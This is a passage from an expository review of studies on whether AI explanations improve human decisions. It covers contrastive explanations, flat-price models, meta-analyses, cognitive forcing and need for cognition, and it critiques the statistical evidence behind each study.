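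The finding fits the idea that people treat an explanation that matches their view as support for it, but the evidence is limited. The researchers assigned whole job centres, three to see explanations and three not, and six centres can be split that way in only 20 ways. But they tested significance by reshuffling individual cases, which makes the result look more certain than six centres can justify. The counsellors had also seen the algorithm's rating before giving their own, so their ratings may partly reflect the algorithm's rather than their own beliefs.

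Whether the estate agents' resistance was a bias depends on how accurate their beliefs were, and there is reason to doubt them. Their beliefs and the SHAP values had the same sign in only 49.6% of cases. If the agents and the AI were both usually right about whether a given fact raised or lowered the price, they would have agreed far more often. At least one of them was therefore frequently wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Selective learning is well supported for this group, but the data don't show whether the agents' confident beliefs were also their more accurate ones, so calling it a bias goes further than the evidence.

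The clearest error in the two experiments came from investors who refused borrowers who the AI predicted would repay. They let one confirmed suspicion override a prediction that already took it into account. These investors had little well-founded knowledge to protect, and they did not think worse of the AI than the other group did.

Feedback might correct such errors, and Bauer and colleagues name its absence as a limitation of both experiments. They also point out that feedback on many real decisions comes late or only in some cases. For example, a lender who turns away competitive applicants never finds out that most of them would have repaid, so the mistaken belief can survive years of experience.

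### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

Bauer and colleagues suggest that managers openly discuss explanations that conflict with what employees believe. An AI system could do some of this itself by comparing its answer with the one the user probably has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built such a system and measured whether people who used it got better at doing the task unaided (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2024).

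Ordinary explanations have been called unilateral because they give the reasons for the AI's choice and ignore the user's thinking. A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why this rather than that?" Unlike a counterfactual, it compares two possible answers to the same case. Choosing the "that" is difficult. Many existing methods use the alternative that comes closest in the AI's calculation, which may not be an answer any person would consider.

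Users had to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for choosing pilates, including its moderate intensity and indoor group setting. Users given the contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

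To produce this text, the researchers first fitted one set of weights to an exercise scientist's choices and another to those of lay people. The lay weights predicted which exercise a typical user would pick. The system then compared the two exercises on each criterion, such as flexibility or intensity:

contrast = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the predicted choice)

A positive result favours the AI's choice, and a negative one favours the user's likely choice. The explanation omits criteria with a result of zero, so it covers only the part of the decision that the user probably got wrong. An LLM turned the remaining points into sentences and added background facts, such as "pilates lengthens muscles".

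The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Does not apply |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
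| Contrast with the user's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with the predicted answer learned reliably more than those who saw ordinary explanations. The extra learning did not noticeably reduce accuracy while the AI was helping, when the two groups were right 56% and 58% of the time. The ordinary explanations also contained useful facts about exercise, but people who saw them did not do reliably better afterwards than people who had received no help.

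The gain is modest, since eight percentage points on five questions is less than half a question per person, and the test followed immediately. The predicted answer also did not clearly work better than a random one, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from anticipating a misconception and how much from having two options to compare. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the person in some respect, and that a model of each individual user might predict mistakes better than their model of the average person.

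The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only if they had AI help. This would make the AI groups look somewhat better. It matters less for the comparison between kinds of explanation, since the rule applied to all of those groups.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 10 of the 14 questions and, on the other four, recommended the wrong answer that lay people were most likely to choose. The explanation then contrasted this answer with an even less suitable exercise, which reinforced the misconception it was supposed to correct. With AI help of any kind, people got 14% of these four questions right, compared with 29% for people working alone. Even asking users for their own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help, perhaps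 because the explanation then gave reasons against that answer. A contrast with a better alternative might have worked differently, but if the system had identified one, it would have recommended it.

How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, much as the lenders in Chromik and colleagues' experiment misjudged their understanding of the AI. Among people shown the predicted contrast, those who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views got 52% right afterwards, against 42% for those who scored low. This fits the idea that people who resist contrary information also learn less from explanations that contradict them. But Buçinca and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about exercise or how sure they were, so whether a contrastive explanation would have changed the confident estate agents' beliefs remains untested.

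## Reviews, exam questions and flat prices: whether explanations improve joint accuracy

In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people used an AI to help them choose exercises. The AI was right more often than they were, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. On such a task, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people accept the AI's answers more often.

Much of the early evidence for explanations came from tasks like this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined eight earlier experiments and found no complementary performance, meaning that in none of them were people and the AI more accurate together than either was alone. In one, crowd workers looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

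When a question has two possible answers, either the person or the AI is right whenever they disagree. A person who always adopts the AI's answer matches its accuracy, and one who adopts it in a random half of disagreements scores, on average, halfway between their own accuracy and the AI's. For the hotel reviews, that halfway score is 69%, which is 18 points above the person's own accuracy and requires no judgement about the AI's advice. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, switching at random gains nothing, and accuracy rises only if the person can tell good advice from bad.

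Some experiments also lacked a group that saw the AI's answers without explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without such a group they could have wrongly concluded that explanations improved decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists that experiment's scores for one task, predicting incomes from census data. People were right 64% of the time alone, 70% with the AI's predictions, and 73% when they also saw rules that explained the predictions. Most of the nine-point gain came from the predictions, and the three points gained by adding the rules were not statistically significant.

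### Reviews and exam questions

Bansal and colleagues looked for tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as mostly positive or mostly negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American law-school admission test. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them, while people in a pilot study had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On the exam questions, the AI scored 65% and the pilot participants 67%.

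The 1,626 participants, about 100 in each group, earned money for every correct answer. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. The remaining groups also saw one of three types of explanation:

- **One-sided:** the words that counted most towards the AI's answer or, for exam questions, a short argument for it.
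- **Two-sided:** the same, plus the case for the AI's second choice.
- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

LIME chose the highlighted words in the reviews. For the exam questions, the researchers wrote the arguments themselves using a practice book, because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. They also marked convincing phrases in the reviews by hand for one more group, to see whether better explanations would help. The approximate average scores in the table come from Schemmer and colleagues' list.

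| Help | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| One-sided explanation as well | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| Two-sided explanation as well | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Adaptive explanation as well | 88% | 92% | 70% |
| Adaptive explanation with phrases marked by hand | 89.5% | 91% | Does not apply |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |

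Every group with AI help did better than both the AI alone and people working alone, so complementary performance is possible. But adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not reliably improve accuracy. The groups were large enough that, judging by the spread of scores, one-sided explanations are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about one point on the beer reviews or three on the exam questions.

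On the beer reviews and exam questions, people who saw one-sided explanations accepted the AI's right answers more often than the confidence group did (a higher agreement rate) and corrected its wrong answers less often (a lower error recovery rate). When the AI is usually right, overall accuracy can stay level because a small rise in agreement offsets a much larger fall in error recovery.

The exception was book reviews, where people with one-sided explanations did about 5% better than the confidence group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less, since everyone found out after each answer whether it was correct. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered exam questions.

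The confidence score alone gave some users a simple mental model of when to trust the AI, which was named Marvin. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." About a quarter of the people who mentioned using the score described a threshold like this. This rule was sensible because, on each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence scores.

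The adaptive explanations relied on the same pattern. They also gave the case for the other answer on those 25 uncertain reviews, but kept one-sided explanations for the other 25. As the researchers intended, people who saw them agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain reviews than people who always saw one-sided explanations. Their accuracy did not reliably improve, though. Doubting the AI helps only readers who can then work out the right answer. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so a reader who rejected all of those answers would have corrected seven mistakes and made 18 new ones.

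Explanations with phrases marked by hand did not reliably raise accuracy either. But on the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

Crowd workers could do these tasks with little training, and on the reviews everyone saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing it first anchored people. An explanation might do more for someone who has already thought about the case.

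### Flat prices

Bansal and colleagues did not test how well participants could predict the AI, so their results cannot show whether a better mental model would have improved their decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues measured both the ability to predict the AI and the quality of decisions in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side.

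Participants had help from a simple model that started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some saw this formula (the clear model), while others saw only the price it predicted (the black box). A longer version used eight inputs but gave almost the same predictions, and participants saw it either as a formula or as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, so differences between groups could come only from how the researchers presented the model.

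In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Ten of the twelve test flats were ordinary, but the other two had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The model overpriced these two because it did not account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom flat needs. Its prediction for the flat with three bathrooms was $700,000 higher than for the same flat with one.

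People who saw the clear model with two inputs were the best at predicting its output, but on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have reduced their errors. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary, the average error was about $232,000 for people with a model, $200,000 for the model itself and $331,000 for people working alone.

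On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw a clear model gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who saw a black box did. The black-box group had a worse mental model. They wrongly expected the model to allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. This mistake may have helped them, because the low guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price.

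The later experiments changed the procedure to find out why clear models had this drawback.

| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | How well people with clear models corrected the large errors, compared with black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse on the flat with three bathrooms |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country | Worse on the flat with three bathrooms |
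| 3 | 999 | People priced every flat before hearing about the model | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output, and a warning about odd layouts for half the participants | Worse without the warning, no reliable difference with it |

Experiment 3 also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to the model's prediction

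Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This weight did not differ reliably between people who saw the clear model with two inputs and people who saw the black box with eight.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. Experiment 4 fits this account, since a red message about the unusual number of bathrooms removed the difference. People did not guess what the model would predict in this experiment, so such guesses are unlikely to be the whole cause. However, the three amounts of money in the formula are not much information. The message also told people to take the layout into account, so it may have influenced those who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted a formula that put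 a price on each one.

The experiments show that people can get better at forward simulation without making better decisions. Forward simulation requires knowing what the model does with its inputs. To correct the model, a person must also notice that this flat is unusual, realise that the model leaves out the feature that makes it so, and know roughly what the flat is worth. Anyone who saw the two-input formula could have worked out that it left out bedrooms, but that helps only if they also ask whether bedrooms matter for this flat.

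A warning about unusual cases seems to work better than a longer explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary flats, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The evidence on large errors is incomplete because the researchers invented the flat with three bathrooms, so there is no true price to compare with people's estimates. The flat with two bathrooms was real. In both experiments that included a group without a model, that group estimated this flat's price most accurately, and people with a clear model did worse than those with a black box. These results are limited to lay people and one simple model, and an estate agent might have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms at once.

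### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate. To compare tasks with different scoring, the analyses here use the standardised mean difference:

effect size = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point in accuracy.

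Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed answers. Haag (2026) pooled 27 such articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used 106 experiments, with and without explanations, to examine the broader question of whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as LLMs, and covers 420 papers.

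| Comparison | Analysis | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against AI without | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| | Haag, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI with explanations against people alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
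| People with AI against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| | *AutoAnalysis* | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| | *AutoAnalysis* | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI advice clearly helps people, but adding explanations brings little further benefit on average. Even this small benefit may be overestimated, since Haag found an effect of 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in the most careful ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

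Schemmer and colleagues' estimate is less certain than Haag's because it comes from only 11 comparisons, two of which tested confidence scores rather than the usual kind of explanation. They counted confidence scores as explanations, so this estimate had to exclude Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which every group with AI help saw those scores. Haag treated confidence scores as part of ordinary AI advice, which seems the better choice for judging what reasons add.

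On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to this. *AutoAnalysis* reports larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

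Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more in the 2024 analysis. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
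|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible and fits the results on flat prices, where people needed to know something about flats. But part of the pattern arises because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A skilled person who ignored the AI would still match the better of the two, person or AI, while an unskilled person who did so would fall well short.

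### Whether to abandon XAI

Some researchers conclude from results like these that XAI has failed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly 50 researchers, argues that the field rests on two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions, and that attempts to reform it may make the confusion worse. The paper objects to explanations added to a complex model afterwards to win users' trust, such as those LIME and SHAP produce, but not to models that people can understand directly or to engineers using explanations for debugging.

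Much of Afroogh and colleagues' argument concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would not be a black box and would need no explanation. If it does not match, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. Afroogh and colleagues also complain that researchers do not agree on who explanations are for or how to measure success. Like Raees and Papangelis, they separate trust from reliance, and they think reliance can depend on a record of correct output.

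They would therefore put most effort into verification, in which experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify how well it performs. They also want firmer scientific foundations, systems designed for particular groups of users, and technical analysis of models that does not claim to explain the world.

The argument about faithfulness is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can leave out most of a computation and still be right about the part that matters. Highlighting, for example, showed that the wolf classifier relied on snow. The flat-price experiments also show that a faithful explanation is not enough to help people correct a model's errors, so replacing black boxes with models that people can read would not solve that problem. The clear model's formula described completely and exactly how it reached its prices, but people who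 saw the formula corrected the model's large errors no better than people who did not, and often worse.

The case for verification has better support. Bansal and colleagues used a simple form of verification when they adjusted their AI's confidence scores for the reviews against known answers, and those scores improved accuracy as much as any explanation did. But users can learn from a record of past performance only how often the system is right, not which of its answers are wrong. Confidence scores help only by indicating which answers are more likely to be wrong.

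The main argument against abandoning XAI is that an average effect near zero can hide tasks on which explanations work. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so a designer might see a clear benefit or clear harm. Haag explains such differences with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. For example, a counterfactual might help someone exploring what would change a prediction, but only slow down someone who must sort cases quickly.

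*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one of the clearest successes. Experts did real tasks from their own field with an AI that either gave only predictions or also showed a heatmap. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps. One possible reason is that a heatmap shows an inspector where to look, and someone who knows the product can check that spot directly. Highlighted words in a review are less conclusive, because the reader still has to weigh them against the rest of the text. If errors are rare, a five-fold drop can amount to only a few percentage points, but even that could be valuable in a factory.

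The reply is sound, but Haag's data suggest such successes are unusual. The analysis includes 68 comparisons between AI with and without explanations. When the five most extreme are left out, most of the variation between studies that chance can't explain disappears, and the average effect stays at 0.10. Some apparent successes are also fragile. The largest benefit in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison, for choosing insulin doses with the help of similar examples, came from a group of 15 people.

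Cognitive fit also needs a stricter test. If researchers judge whether an explanation suited the task only after seeing whether it worked, the theory can account for any result. Haag could test one simple predictor, the type of explanation, and found no reliable differences between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. In a more convincing experiment, researchers would specify in advance which tasks a heatmap should help with and which it should not, then give the same people both kinds of task.

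## Judging meals: making people think before they accept advice

Even an explanation that suits the task cannot help people who barely look at it. Participants in a forward simulation test have to study the explanation because they are asked to predict what the AI will do. A loan officer has to decide whether to approve a loan and can ignore the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these two kinds of task.

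### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

The researchers showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time. For half the plates, its explanation showed four other plates the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

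One group of 183 crowd workers predicted the AI's answers. Another 102 people gave their own answers. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no AI.

| Task | Result | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Correct predictions when the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
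| | Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding with the AI | Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

A designer who relied on the prediction test would have seen no difference in accuracy and chosen the similar plates because people preferred them. A designer who relied on the decision-makers' preferences would have chosen the ingredient lists, although people using them corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. Trust ratings reversed between the tasks, as preferences did. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

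The similar plates probably helped because they made some mistakes easy to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A person can notice that without knowing how much fat either contains, and on a yes-or-no question, someone who doubts the AI's answer has only one other to choose. Knowledge of nutrition is unlikely to explain the result, since people without the AI were right only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

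A list that names the wrong ingredients also reveals the mistake, but only to someone who compares it with the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found this comparison tiring and followed the AI instead. In the prediction task, 61% said the lists required more thought.

The advantage of the similar plates had little effect on overall accuracy, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates. Calculated from the table, overall accuracy was about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. Both kinds of explanation did better than showing only the AI's answers, which gave 68%.

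The prediction test may also have been poor. Participants could see each plate's true fat content, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have correctly predicted 75% of its answers, more than the 64% that participants did. The designer might have learned more from a better forward simulation test.

Eleven other people, mostly graduate students, judged the meals' fat content while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to talk made them think harder. If so, the people who thought aloud about the lending table in Chromik and colleagues' experiment may also have studied it more carefully than ordinary users would.

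Six years later, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, still complain that most evaluations of explanations use substitute measures that rarely reflect how useful the explanations are. They suggest complementing user tests with LLMs that can read images and stand in for human participants. In adapted versions of five human studies, 14 such models tended to rank the explanations in the same order as the human results, though not reliably in every study.

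### Three ways to interrupt a habit

According to dual-process theory, people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on mental shortcuts, while System 2 is slow and deliberate and takes effort. Because shortcuts work well for most everyday decisions, people seldom switch to System 2.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply this theory to explanations. Designers assume that users will examine each explanation slowly, but users may instead form a general rule, such as "this AI is usually right", and apply it to every case. The mere presence of an explanation can then make the AI seem more competent, as the empty explanations in the diet app did, and making explanations clearer would not help users who don't read them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a rival account, in which people check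 explanations when checking is easy enough to be worth the effort.

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgments. These are examples of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case as they decide. Buçinca and colleagues adapted it for AI advice in three designs. In the first, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. In the second, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and had to wait 30 seconds for its advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

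The task was to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants looked at a photograph, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something that had fewer but tasted similar. Each choice had about ten options, so guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

The simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, each with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it did not recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. For example, it might overlook the rice and recommend replacing the broccoli.

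The analysis covered 199 crowd workers. Each used two randomly chosen designs, with 12 scored meals for each. The designs were the forcing ones, a version without AI, and two ordinary ones that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One of the ordinary designs also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
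| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly chose | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Fully correct answer, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Fully correct answer when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When people chose which ingredient to replace, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still found the right ingredient only about half as often as people who had no AI. For the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

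The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, and neither did the two ordinary ones. Few people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference and is a poor guide to which kind of forcing to choose.

### The cost in good advice and time

Forcing did not raise accuracy over all the meals, apparently because it made people less accurate when the AI was right. On the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points. On the rest, the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. This drop was smaller, but it applied to three times as many meals, so it nearly cancelled the gain.

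With the same behaviour and a different AI, the balance would change.

| Accuracy of the AI | Right ingredient with ordinary explanations | Right ingredient with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 51% |
| 75% | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 63% |

The two designs break even when the AI is right about 80% of the time. These figures come from rounded averages, and people would probably behave differently with a better or worse AI. The five-point loss also includes people who never clicked the button, so it only roughly measures how much good advice people saw and rejected.

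The added time is clearest for the waiting design. Participants took an average of 15 minutes for 26 meals and some questionnaires, or about 35 seconds per meal, so a 30-second wait is substantial. A loan officer with 40 applications a day would spend 20 minutes waiting. Deciding first adds less time for someone who would have thought about the case anyway, but Buçinca and colleagues did not compare how long people took with each design.

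They suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, such as when the AI is unsure. This would reduce both drawbacks, provided that the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations followed a similar principle but did not reliably improve accuracy.

### Whether people dislike what helps them

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings barely support this. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with ordinary explanations, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91 respectively. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

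The conclusion rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system less did better. But someone who notices the AI's mistakes will both overrule it and trust it less, so the same correlation could appear even if everyone used the same design.

The 2020 experiment is better evidence of a gap between liking an explanation and benefiting from it, because the same people used both kinds of explanation. They preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates.

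### Need for cognition

People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Those who score high on it tend to seek more information and use complicated software features more. Buçinca and colleagues therefore worried that forcing would mainly help people who were already doing well. They measured the trait with four questions and split the participants at the median.

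| When the AI was wrong | High scorers, ordinary explanations | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, ordinary explanations | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly chose | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Fully correct answer | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The paper concludes that forcing benefited high scorers more, because they gave significantly more fully correct answers and over-relied significantly less, while low scorers did not improve significantly on either measure. However, a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. Fully correct answers rose by nine points among high scorers and three points among low scorers, and the difference between these gains is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the groups are treated as independent. Both groups improved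 by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

More surprisingly, when given ordinary explanations, high scorers followed the AI's wrong choices more often than low scorers did. This was partly because low scorers more often picked an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's choice. Over all meals, high scorers gave fully correct answers 44% of the time, compared with 23% for low scorers. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers showed no such difference. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that designers could use stricter forcing for people who get less enjoyment from thinking.

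Two later papers give little support for tailoring designs to this trait. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications. Depending on their group, participants had no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation. Among those who saw explanations, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the decisions. Both ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

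The participants did not have to do anything to see the explanations, so this result does not contradict the one on forcing. Cau and Spano suspected that the trait matters mainly when people have to work to get an explanation. They cite two experiments with a music recommender. In one, users had to open the explanations, which made low scorers more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident. In the other, the explanations were always visible and the trait made no difference. But in Cau and Spano's own earlier experiment with job applications, people also had to request explanations, and high and low scorers did not differ.

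In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), Cau and Spano reanalysed data from 242 participants in the loan and job experiments to compare local explanations with more general accounts of the model, such as rules. When the AI was both wrong and unsure, local explanations reduced over-reliance among low scorers and increased it among high scorers. This finding comes from only 133 decisions and barely reaches statistical significance, so it could easily be chance. Still, both it and the high scorers' willingness to follow the AI on meals count against the assumption that people who enjoy thinking are safer from bad advice. Such people may take explanations more seriously, including misleading ones.

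### Forcing since 2021

Other researchers have had mixed results with forcing. In the 2024 exercise experiment, people who gave their own answer first followed the AI's wrong advice about as often as everyone else. Cau and Spano cite several studies that warn about asking people to decide first. People may score higher simply because they agree with the AI more, including when it is wrong, without thinking more critically.

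Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments to see how various interventions affected appropriate reliance. They counted seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. Most of the experiments also asked all participants to decide before seeing the advice, so the comparison groups were often already using a mild form of forcing.

Nobody yet knows much about the long-term effects. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) observes that researchers have mainly tested forcing within single sessions. Over several months, a loan officer might get into the habit of thinking first, or might learn to enter any answer just to see the advice.

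### Leaving the last step to the user

Partial explanations give users relevant information and leave them to draw the conclusion. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this in 2022, again with questions about nutrition. Participants made better decisions whether they saw an explanation alone or with a recommendation, but they learned about nutrition only when there was no recommendation. According to Cau and Spano, participants who scored high on need for cognition learned more from the explanations alone than low scorers did.

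Without a recommendation, people cannot over-rely on one, and researchers cannot count how much good advice they reject. The risk is that someone draws the wrong conclusion from the explanation and has no answer from the AI to correct it. For a person who will later face similar decisions without help, the learning may be worth this risk.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, turned explanations into questions. For a loan, a causal explanation might be "This applicant is likely to default because the current job began three months ago." The question might be "If someone began a job three months ago, does it follow that they are likely to default?" The study had 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. They were better at judging whether statements were logically valid when the AI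 gave them questions than when it gave them causal explanations.

This is a narrower skill than making a good decision. A question can lead the loan officer to notice that a reason is weak, but the officer still won't know from it whether the application contains a false statement or whether short employment predicts default. Answering also takes more effort than reading, which matters more when the officer has forty applications to review instead of one.

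### Evidence without a recommendation

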